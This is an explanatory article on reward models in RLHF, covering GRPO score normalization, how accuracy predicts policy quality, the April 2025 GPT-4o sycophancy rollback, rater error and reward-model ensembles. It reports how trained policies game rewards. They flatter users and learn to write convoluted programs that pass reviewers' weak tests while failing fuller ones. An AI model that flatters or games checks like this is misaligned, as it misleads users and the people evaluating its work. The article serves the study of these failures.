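Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular alternative to PPO, rescales the scores for every prompt, which might seem an easy fix for flat scores. It samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

In the three-response example, rescaling turns the flat model's scores into 1.22, 0 and −1.22 and the steep model's into 1.41, −0.82 and −0.59. One training step now raises average quality to 0.632 with the flat model, which is more accurate, and to 0.622 with the steep one. The argument that low variance makes a more accurate model train a worse policy fails when scores are exact and rescaled separately for each prompt.

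Razin and colleagues report that multiplying all of a reward model's scores by a constant did not change the trends. They suggest that when the gradient is tiny, estimates of it from a few samples are mostly noise, which the multiplication amplifies. This explanation seems incomplete, because multiplying exact scores enlarges the signal and the sampling noise equally. Another possible reason is their optimizer, Adam, which divides its steps by the recent size of the gradients and so cancels much of any uniform change. They got similar results with a second way of normalizing, but it used one divisor per reward model, which cannot help a model that gives nearly equal scores to different responses on only half of its prompts.

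They repeated the comparison of public reward models on the small policies with GRPO, but without the flattened model, and the best reward model again depended on the policy. The training runs also sampled only two responses per prompt. With two responses, dividing by the standard deviation turns any gap between their scores, however small, into the same pair of values, one positive and one negative. If the GRPO runs kept that setting, only the order of the scores mattered, and the differences between policies must have come from something other than low variance, such as accuracy on each policy's own responses.

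### How well accuracy predicts the result

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured the link between accuracy and policy quality more broadly. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same data, each with a different share of the labels reversed. Each model served as the gold model with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold score from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold model directly. If the proxy adds 1.5 points and direct optimization adds 2, the result is 0.75.

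The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems a little harsh, but reward models of similar accuracy did produce quite different policies. Accuracy predicted results best when measured on pairs of middling and poor responses for best-of-n, and on pairs of top and middling responses for PPO, presumably because PPO moves the policy further and makes top responses common.

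If a proxy's errors were just bell-curve noise, accuracy would be enough to predict how much quality each point of score brings. That amount is the fraction Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)) from the regressional case of Goodhart's law, and it works out as

sin²(π · (accuracy − ½)),

where π is the number 3.14 and not the policy. An accuracy of 75 percent would mean half a point of quality per point of score. The experiments departed from this curve. With one reward model as gold, quality hardly fell at all under best-of-n, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy, even though some of the pairs had similar accuracies. Accuracy counts errors without showing whether they lie among the responses that optimization will favour.

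The set-up is narrow because all ten reward models share a base model and differ only in random label errors. Reward models with different training data could vary more at the same accuracy.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make a stronger claim in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reporting that moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. They used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to give long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness. Chen and colleagues varied the accuracy of these reward models by training them for between 2 and 5,730 steps. On all three qualities, the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy.

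This is weak evidence that more accurate reward models train worse policies in general. Other reward models scored the final policies, and they were hardly more accurate than the ones under test. For relevance, the scoring model was 69.6 percent accurate, while the best model under test reached 69 percent. A policy that scored lower may therefore not be worse. The study also covers only one dataset, with 3,853 training questions, and one reward model architecture. Score variance does not consistently explain the pattern either. The reward model that trained the best policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate one for relevance and completeness, but less variable scores for factuality.

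### RewardBench 2 and the policy's family

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, published a harder accuracy test and checked whether its scores predict anything useful. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts covering factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties between equally good answers. For most prompts the reward model must pick the one correct response from four, so random guessing would score 25 percent. Reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench.

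RewardBench 2 scores predicted best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt from one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and used 113 reward models to choose among them on seven benchmarks of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and its average result across the benchmarks was 0.87.

Malik and colleagues got a different result with PPO, which they used to train the same Tulu policy against 17 reward models. Reward models with low test scores produced poor policies, but those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 led to about the same final performance. These policies matched a version of Tulu trained with DPO on the same preference data. The DPO version averaged 60.3 on nine benchmarks, up from 54.1 before preference training.

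Some top-scoring reward models barely improved the policy, and these came from a different line of models than the policy. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct trained Tulu poorly, even though both started from the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. Results also dropped, though less sharply, when the reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Changing the KL penalty did not recover the lost performance.

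Malik and colleagues attribute this to the difference between responses that resemble the policy's own and responses that don't. The contrast with best-of-n partly supports this explanation. In best-of-n, the reward models also scored Tulu's responses, and mismatched ones did well. But best-of-16 moves the policy by at most 1.84 nats, while PPO can move it much further, to responses that only a reward model with a similar training history may score reliably. Nobody has isolated this mechanism, and a difference in the size of score gaps could also contribute. Malik and colleagues advise applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

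### Score gaps between equally good answers

High variance is useful only if it reflects real differences in quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) gives the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gave answers to this prompt scores that varied mostly for reasons unrelated to correctness. It scored Novak Djokovic, the men's singles champion, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. Farah's score was lower than the −18.8 it gave Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year.

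Viswanathan and colleagues therefore split accuracy into two measures. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two unequal responses scores higher. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score the same, within a small tolerance. On the ties in RewardBench 2, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 99 percent and a specificity of 42 percent. (ArmoRM, the gold standard in the flattened-model experiment, had a specificity of only 35 percent, so part of the "true quality" there was probably spurious too.)

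GRPO makes this problem worse. If three equally good answers score 0.52, 0.51 and 0.50, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.22, 0 and −1.22, the same values that three answers of clearly different quality could get. If the highest-scoring answer tends to have a harmless feature, such as a famous name, the policy learns to produce that feature.

To counter this, Viswanathan and colleagues run the reward model four times on each response, with a random 2 percent of its internal units switched off, and use the spread of the scores to estimate uncertainty. They group responses whose scores are probably equivalent and replace each score with its group's rank. If all the responses to a prompt fall into one group, the reward has no effect on the policy update for that prompt.

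One experiment tested this on a reward model with a deliberate flaw. Most of its training pairs rewarded following instructions, but 20 percent rewarded hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores followed instructions better at first, then filled its answers with "possibly" and got worse at the task. A policy trained on grouped scores hedged less and kept its performance.

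Results with four ordinary reward models were encouraging but noisy. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons using GRPO and made no clear difference in the other 14. Each comparison had only three runs per method, and some runs varied widely. On a mathematics test, one average fell from 51.6 to 33.4 with grouping, but this did not count as a clear loss because a single run had collapsed and widened the spread. Grouping can also erase real differences. For one reward model, it raised specificity from 41 to 79 percent but lowered discriminative ability from 97 to 83 percent.

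For reinforcement learning, a reward model needs to rank the policy's own responses correctly, including the good ones that training will make more common. It also needs to give clearly different scores to responses of different quality and nearly the same score to equally good ones. A developer can check much of this before training by sampling several responses per prompt from the starting policy, measuring the spread of their scores and having judges compare some of them. Razin and colleagues used 500 prompts with ten responses each. This check covers only the start of training, because the responses change as the policy does.

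## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when the ratings are at fault

Accuracy tests for reward models treat someone's judgments, usually those of human raters, as correct. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Users had liked the update in trials, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, or winning a person's approval at the expense of what is true or good for them.

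The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to change the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It published a short explanation on 29 April and the longer one on 2 May.

OpenAI trains GPT-4o on several reward signals, which cover, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal useful in general, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal,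 which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to too much focus on short-term feedback.

A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays exactly as it was. Suppose that the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering answer, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points above the correction. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction wins by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, flattery wins by 0.2. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights.)

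OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, as did its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' positive response. The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting the problem because they relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. This was much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal, so if users liked flattery, it would score well on both.

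Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, gives a blunter account. Four employees said users preferred the update, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too quick to validate users and keep conversations going, and three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing.

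### Two errors in one score

A reward model can be wrong because it predicts the ratings badly, or because it predicts them well and the ratings are a poor measure of quality. Let r be the reward model's score, h the score that would reproduce the raters' verdicts exactly, and g true quality. Then

r − g = (r − h) + (h − g).

The first bracket is prediction error and the second is rater error. Fitting the reward model more closely to its data does not change the rater error, and an accuracy test that uses the same raters cannot detect it.

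Suppose a user states a false belief and the policy is initially equally likely to agree or to correct it. If 60 percent of raters prefer the agreeing answer, a reward model that predicts their preferences perfectly scores it log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58, and agrees 98 percent of the time. Training therefore greatly amplifies the raters' preference even when the reward model makes no errors. If 60 percent had preferred the correction, the same training would have produced a policy that corrects the user 98 percent of the time.

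### Whether raters prefer agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for such a bias in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or assertive, and a regression estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choice. The regression predicted unseen choices 71.3 percent of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, and truthfulness also helped an answer win, but no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

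For a second test, Sharma and colleagues prepared two answers to each of 266 common misconceptions, a persuasive one that agreed with the user and a helpful one that explained the mistake. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without access to the internet. They tended to prefer the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 showed a similar weakness, and on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time.

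To test the effect of optimizing for these preferences, the researchers sampled 4,096 answers per misconception from a model told to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer that the Claude 2 reward model scored highest was sycophantic about 75 percent of the time. A judge that always preferred truthful answers would have chosen a sycophantic one only about 25 percent of the time, presumably because no truthful answer was available. So the reward model chose a sycophantic answer in roughly two out of three cases where a truthful one was available.

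Not all of that is rater error. When the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful answers, the same reward model picked truthful answers more often, which suggests that it could partly distinguish them from untruthful ones. In another test, optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model with best-of-n sampling reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured. Some kinds rose during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present when that stage began. These mixed results would be expected if raters favour the truth on most questions but fail to recognize it on hard ones.

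Agreement is often the right response, and the regression did not separate deserved agreement from flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated them in three datasets by using a language model to grade how strongly each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. In validation, the model's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched human labels about 92 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

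| Dataset and raters | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: crowdworkers playing the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena: users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

These figures weaken the idea that human raters simply like to be agreed with. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets, and much of the preference for agreement concerns claims that deserve it. But the 23.4 points for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena are a large exception. That dataset is the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs data, because its raters are real users judging answers to their own questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a reward model could learn a general link between agreement and reward even from data where most of the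 agreement is deserved, but they didn't test this by training models on these ratings.

### Reviewers who accept wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Wen and colleagues who studied reward model accuracy, tested how well people judge a model's outputs before and after RLHF. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, the model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program. The answers were judged by 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes for each, and the programs by 10 computing students, who had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. The judges saw outputs from before and after training for 250 questions in each task, without knowing which was which.

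Training hardly changed how often the outputs were correct, but the judges approved more of them. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted as correct.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on ratings of such answers | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
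| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model. Their judges typically wrote two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward correlated at 0.59 with the judges' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one judge and another, so it had little room to improve as a predictor of ratings. The trained model still learned to write tangled programs that passed the judges' tests but failed the benchmark's fuller set. The judges spent slightly more time on these programs than on the model's earlier ones, yet made more mistakes.

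The question-answering half of this evidence has not held up well. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88 percent of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story. The policy could therefore seldom work out the right answer, and its reward did not depend on the facts of the story. Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had limited the information intentionally, since real raters don't check everything either, but their paper does not mention this.

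Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model and a newer policy that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the full story. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, while in the original training it had stayed near 50. When they shortened the policy's stories and hid them from the reward model again, the new policy learned to do little better than guess, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the repaired training would still lead to judges being fooled more often.

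The programming result has held up better, mainly because nobody has repeated the experiment. Chandna and colleagues found that the study's training code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense programs. With only 10 judges, the rise in their error rate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The experiments show that training can make wrong answers more convincing when the reward is based on an inadequate check, but they are a poor guide to how large the effect is in a well-run RLHF system.

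### How much the reward signal explains

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says only that each change may have played a part. It hasn't published a comparison of the model trained with and without the thumbs signal, which would be the obvious test. The update also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations, which is another plausible cause. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a short, matching profile of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, and by 21 points for GPT-4o Mini, without any retraining.

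The system prompt may have contributed too. Fortune (2025) reported a hacker's claim that the prompt used with the update included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and that the prompt after the rollback did not. OpenAI had edited the prompt on the Sunday to reduce the flattery. Because the prompt and the model both changed within about two days, the improvement afterwards does not show how much each contributed to the flattery.

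A controlled experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows that a reward can produce this kind of behaviour. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against an AI judge whose instructions either emphasized a value such as supportiveness or favoured its opposite. For all 20 values, inappropriate agreement was more common with the emphasizing instructions, averaging 39.9 percent against 36.9 percent with the opposing ones. The effect is small, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it.

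The thumbs signal therefore probably helped cause the flattery, but this isn't established, and public information isn't enough to estimate how much it contributed. There is much stronger evidence that user approval failed as a launch test. OpenAI and its employees agree that users in the trials liked the version the company had to withdraw, and this is true whatever made the model sycophantic.

### Remedies that reach rater error

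Training more reward models on the same ratings and combining their scores can reduce prediction error, but they all still learn to predict h instead of g. Collecting more votes per comparison helps only where most raters are right. If five raters each independently pick the truthful answer 60 percent of the time, the majority picks it 68 percent of the time, but if each picks it 40 percent of the time, that falls to 32 percent.

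Better-informed raters can reduce errors in the ratings. The crowdworkers who judged the misconceptions could not look anything up, and giving them sources, more time or help with checking might change their verdicts on the hard cases. The repaired question-answering experiment also suggests that better information helps, but the policy got the full story back too, so the experiment doesn't show how much the better-informed reward model contributed.

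Checking answers directly avoids the raters. When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct choices and programs that passed every test, correctness improved and the false positive rate rose much less. The check has to be thorough, though. Their original programming reward also ran tests, but only two, compared with an average of 34 per problem in the full benchmark.

No comparable check exists for much of the personal advice that people ask ChatGPT for. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and letting expert testers' judgement block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which may not help much if the company measures satisfaction by ratings or return visits. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites research in which people rated sycophantic answers higher in quality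 and were more willing to return to the AI that gave them.

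## Five reward models instead of one

Even with sound ratings, a reward model makes prediction errors, and many of them come from randomness in training. The scoring layer starts from random values, and the comparisons arrive in a random order. Two reward models that differ only in these ways may agree on familiar responses but score an unfamiliar one quite differently. Using an ensemble of several reward models reduces the effect of such errors somewhat, because an error that only one member makes counts for less in the combined score.

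Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) say their paper, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, is the first study of ensembles as a defence against overoptimization in language models. They repeated the gold-model experiment with openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxies had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. The gold model, AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of the policy's responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers also made a noisy copy of the dataset with 25 percent of the labels wrong, to match roughly how often human raters disagree.

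Each ensemble had five reward models, trained on the same comparisons with the same settings but different random seeds. Coste and colleagues trained every model on the full dataset because reward models trained on less data performed worse. The five models therefore started from the same pretrained network and learned from the same labels, including the incorrect ones.

### Three ways to combine the scores

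If the k members give a response the scores r₁, …, r_k, the combined reward can be

mean: R = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

minimum: R = the lowest of r₁, …, r_k

variance penalty: R = mean − λ · variance,

where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement costs. Coste and colleagues call the minimum "worst-case optimization" and the variance penalty "uncertainty-weighted optimization".

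Here are two invented responses, with λ = 0.5:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| B | 3.0, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

B scores higher under the mean, while A scores higher under the minimum and the variance penalty. Suppose that the 3.0 is a mistake and A is better. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the optimal policy for the mistaken member alone would multiply the odds of B against A by e^20, or nearly 500 million. Averaging cuts that factor to e^1, about 2.7, but training still shifts the odds toward the worse response. With the variance penalty, the odds shift toward A by a factor of about 33.

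The variance penalty also limits how much a policy can gain by exploiting one member. If one member's score rᵢ goes up slightly while the others stay the same, the combined reward changes at the rate

(1/k) · [1 − 2λ(rᵢ − mean)].

This is negative when rᵢ exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2λ), which is 1 point for λ = 0.5. In the example, the mistaken score is already 1.9 points above the mean, so raising it further would lower the reward for B.

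The minimum is stricter because one low score is enough to give a response a low reward. If each member independently had a 10 percent chance of overrating a bad response, all five would overrate it only once in 100,000 cases. Real members are not independent, and the next section covers the errors they share. The minimum can also give good responses a low reward. A response with scores of 3.0, 2.8, 0.8, 2.9 and 3.0 has a mean of 2.5, but its minimum is below A's. With the variance penalty, it still scores 2.14, well above A.

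Both rules require the members' scores to be comparable. Comparisons don't determine a reward model's zero point, so one member's scores may all be higher or lower than another's by a constant. The mean ranks responses the same way after such a shift, but the minimum may not. A member whose scores were all 10 points lower than the others' would always supply the minimum, and the ensemble would behave like a single reward model. The scale matters too, since doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance.

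### Results with best-of-n and PPO

Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or about 8.4 nats. With noisy labels, the gold score under a typical 44-million-parameter proxy rose and then fell. It also fell eventually under the mean of five such proxies, but not under the minimum or the variance penalty. At the largest n, all three kinds of ensemble improved on the average single proxy by about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with noisy ones. (The paper's abstract gives the improvement as up to 70 percent.)

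Those percentages depend on where the gold score's zero point is set, so win rates are easier to interpret. The table gives the percentage of comparisons, all with noisy labels, in which the ensemble's response had a higher gold score than a single proxy's. A win rate of 50 percent would mean no difference.

| Method and proxy size | Mean of five | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n, 7 million | 57.7 | 61.3 |
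| Best-of-n, 44 million | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| Best-of-n, 1.3 billion | 72.3 | 73.8 |
| PPO, 7 million | 50.8 | 59.0 |
| PPO, 1.3 billion | 56.2 | 63.1 |

With best-of-n, plain averaging accounted for most of the gain. For the 44-million-parameter proxies, the gold score rose by 75 percent, but the ensemble won only about 58 percent of comparisons, and penalizing disagreement added less than half a point. With PPO, the penalty mattered much more, since the mean of five small proxies was hardly better than one of them.

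When Coste and colleagues used PPO to optimize the ensemble's mean score with noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew to about 2.5 times its starting value, so the policy was drifting toward responses on which the members disagreed. With a variance penalty of only λ = 0.1, the variance grew by about 20 percent.

Without a KL penalty, neither taking the ensemble's minimum score nor penalizing variance fully prevented overoptimization under PPO. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 did prevent it, with no notable loss of quality. A single proxy needed a penalty of 0.2, and the resulting policy was significantly worse. In the original gold-model experiment, a KL penalty did no more than early stopping. An ensemble with a small penalty kept the gold score near its best even when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000, so training didn't have to be stopped at the peak.

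The results did not depend much on λ. Ensembles of four or five members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, but there was little difference between four and five.

The ensemble is compared with the average of the five single proxies, whose results varied. Among the 44-million-parameter proxies trained on clean labels, the one with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not lead to overoptimization, while some with lower losses did. A developer who trained only one reward model might get a good one by luck but couldn't tell from its held-out loss, and using an ensemble makes the result depend less on that luck.

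The variance penalty doesn't make the responses true. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, a policy trained with PPO against a single proxy reward model kept repeating that Seattle-Tacoma was a "major hub". The policy trained with the variance penalty gave a much tidier answer, but it placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south.

### Cheaper ensembles

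Five separate reward models take five times the memory of one, and each must score every response. This is practical for models with 44 million parameters but requires a lot of memory and computation for models with many billions.

An ensemble needs less memory and computation if its members share most of their network. A reward model has a large network, which turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called features, and a final linear layer, or head, which turns the features into a score. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three heads on one network of 1.3 billion parameters and used the lowest of the three scores. Each extra head adds only a few thousand parameters. They trained a policy of the same size with PPO and measured quality with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. The three-headed model reduced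 overoptimization compared with a single reward model and reached gold scores similar to those of three separate models. It needed only one training pass over the comparisons, whereas each separate model had three.

Sharing a network makes these savings possible but limits how much the heads can differ. If f is the list of features and w₁ and w₂ are the weights of two heads, their scores differ by (w₁ − w₂) · f, apart from a constant. Each head gives the same score to two responses with the same features, however different their quality. So if the shared network fails to distinguish padding from information, no head can correct it. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work on summarization in which the uncertainty estimates from such an ensemble were only weakly related to the reward model's actual errors. They suspect that their more open-ended instructions suit the method better, but they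 tested it on only one dataset. More heads would require almost no extra computation, but Ahmed and colleagues suggest that going beyond three may add more noise than useful variety.

Weight averaging further reduces the compute needed for scoring. In *WARM* (2024), Ramé and colleagues propose averaging each parameter across several reward models to make a single model. Training takes as much compute as for a full ensemble, but scoring a response takes no more than with one reward model.

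The average of several networks' parameters need not be a sensible network, but it can be if the members are close together. Write each member's parameters as θᵢ = θ̄ + δᵢ, where θ̄ is the average. For small δᵢ, the member's score is approximately

r(θᵢ) ≈ r(θ̄) + δᵢ · ∇r(θ̄).

The δᵢ sum to zero by definition, so the last term disappears when averaged over the members. The averaged model therefore gives about the same score as the mean of the ensemble. The approximation gets worse as the members move apart, so they need the same architecture and should start from the same pretrained network.

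The averaged model produces a single score, so it is no longer possible to take the minimum of the members' scores or penalize their disagreement. This is a disadvantage if the aim is to stop PPO from exploiting a single member, because the mean was the weakest of the three rules in that setting. But the averaged model only approximates the mean, so it could perform somewhat better or worse.

### How fast the average approaches the truth

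*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) gives a theoretical reason for averaging reward models. It compares the optimal policy for the true reward with the optimal policy for the average of n reward models, both under the same KL penalty. It proves that the expected gap in true quality between the two policies shrinks at a rate of 1/√n or faster.

The proof has two steps. First, for bounded rewards, the gap is at most

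C · (standard deviation of r*) · √(average of (R_n − r*)²),

where the standard deviation and the average are taken over the starting policy's responses, and C depends on the KL penalty. A policy trained on a nearly correct reward is therefore nearly as good as one trained on the correct reward. Second, if the members' errors are independent and average zero, with variance s², the error of their mean has variance s²/n. The square root of that is s/√n.

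Going from one reward model to five thus reduces the bound to 1/√5 of its original value, or about 45 percent. Halving that value takes 20 reward models. The theorem doesn't determine the size of the gap, because C can be large, especially when the KL penalty is weak.

The result assumes that, for every response, the scores from all the reward models that training might produce average out to the true reward. Training with different random seeds on the same data doesn't guarantee this. Adding models to the ensemble averages out the error that varies with the seed, but the mean then approaches the score that this dataset and training method produce on average, including any bias in the ratings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave systematic bias to future work.

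The theorem also covers only the mean, not the minimum or the variance penalty, and it applies to policies that reach the exact optimum. In their experiments, best-of-n came close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL, but PPO and GRPO fell well short of it. The theorem therefore describes best-of-n better than it describes PPO, which fits the results of Coste and colleagues.

### Tests from 2026

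Ensembles are barely more accurate than single reward models. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) compared single reward models of about 2 billion parameters with ensembles of them. On held-out comparisons from the training dataset, the ensembles were 0.3 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. Using ten times as much data improved the single models by 2.1 and 3.3 points. Results on other test sets were mixed. On RewardBench, one ensemble scored 2.1 points higher than a single model and another scored 1.2 points lower.

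This is consistent with the larger gains that Coste and colleagues found after optimization. Best-of-n selects the response with the highest score, and averaging helps most at that extreme because a large error by one ensemble member does the most damage there.

A test with newer policies is less favourable to ensembles. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts or follow AlpacaFarm's instructions. They used a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's average score but does not divide by the standard deviation. Each ensemble had three members, and the reward was the mean of their scores minus a penalty proportional to the standard deviation. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a gold model preferred the policy's response to a reference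 response.

| Task and policy | Before training | One reward model | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

The ensemble did worse than a single reward model in all four summarization tests. It did better on instructions, where training against a single model made the policy worse, but training against the ensemble only left it about as good as before.

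These results deserve some caution. Ono and colleagues were testing their own method against ensembles and other methods. To keep the total size similar, they built most ensembles from smaller reward models, for example three of 410 million parameters in place of one of 1 billion. They also used three members, where Coste and colleagues had found four or five better. The ensemble results for the three largest set-ups (Pythia 2.8B and Qwen2.5 3B on summaries, and Qwen2.5 3B on instructions) come from single runs. But the smaller reward models don't explain the worst result, because the win rate was only 5.9 percent when Ono and colleagues repeated the Pythia 1B test with three full-sized ones.

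The quality of the individual reward models may explain more. In the Pythia 1B test, the single reward model agreed with the gold model on only about 53 percent of pairs of the policy's own responses, averaged over training. That is little better than guessing, and combining three reward models of that quality can't be expected to produce a good one.

Their own method tries to get some of the benefit of an ensemble from a single reward model. For each response, it calculates how much the head's weights would have to change before the response's score crossed the average of its group. That distance is

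|score − group average| / ‖features − average features‖.

If the distance is small, a slightly different reward model might have pushed the response's probability in the opposite direction, so the method reduces the response's influence on the update or reverses it. The method beat ordinary training against one reward model in five of the six set-ups, and raised the win rate in the Pythia 1B test from 21 to 60 percent. These results come from the method's inventors and need independent confirmation.

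The largest policy in the ensemble comparisons has only 3 billion parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the 2022 InstructGPT policy, so the experiments can't show how much an ensemble would help a large commercial model.

One summary from the Pythia 1B test shows how badly an ensemble can fail. The post was by a teenager who didn't know how to let a girl down, and the policy trained against the ensemble produced little more than the word "help" repeated. The gold model scored this summary at −16.6, compared with −8.6 for the one from the policy trained against a single reward model. The penalty may have been too weak, but a stronger one would not help if all three members overrated this kind of text by about the same amount.

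## Errors that every member of an ensemble shares

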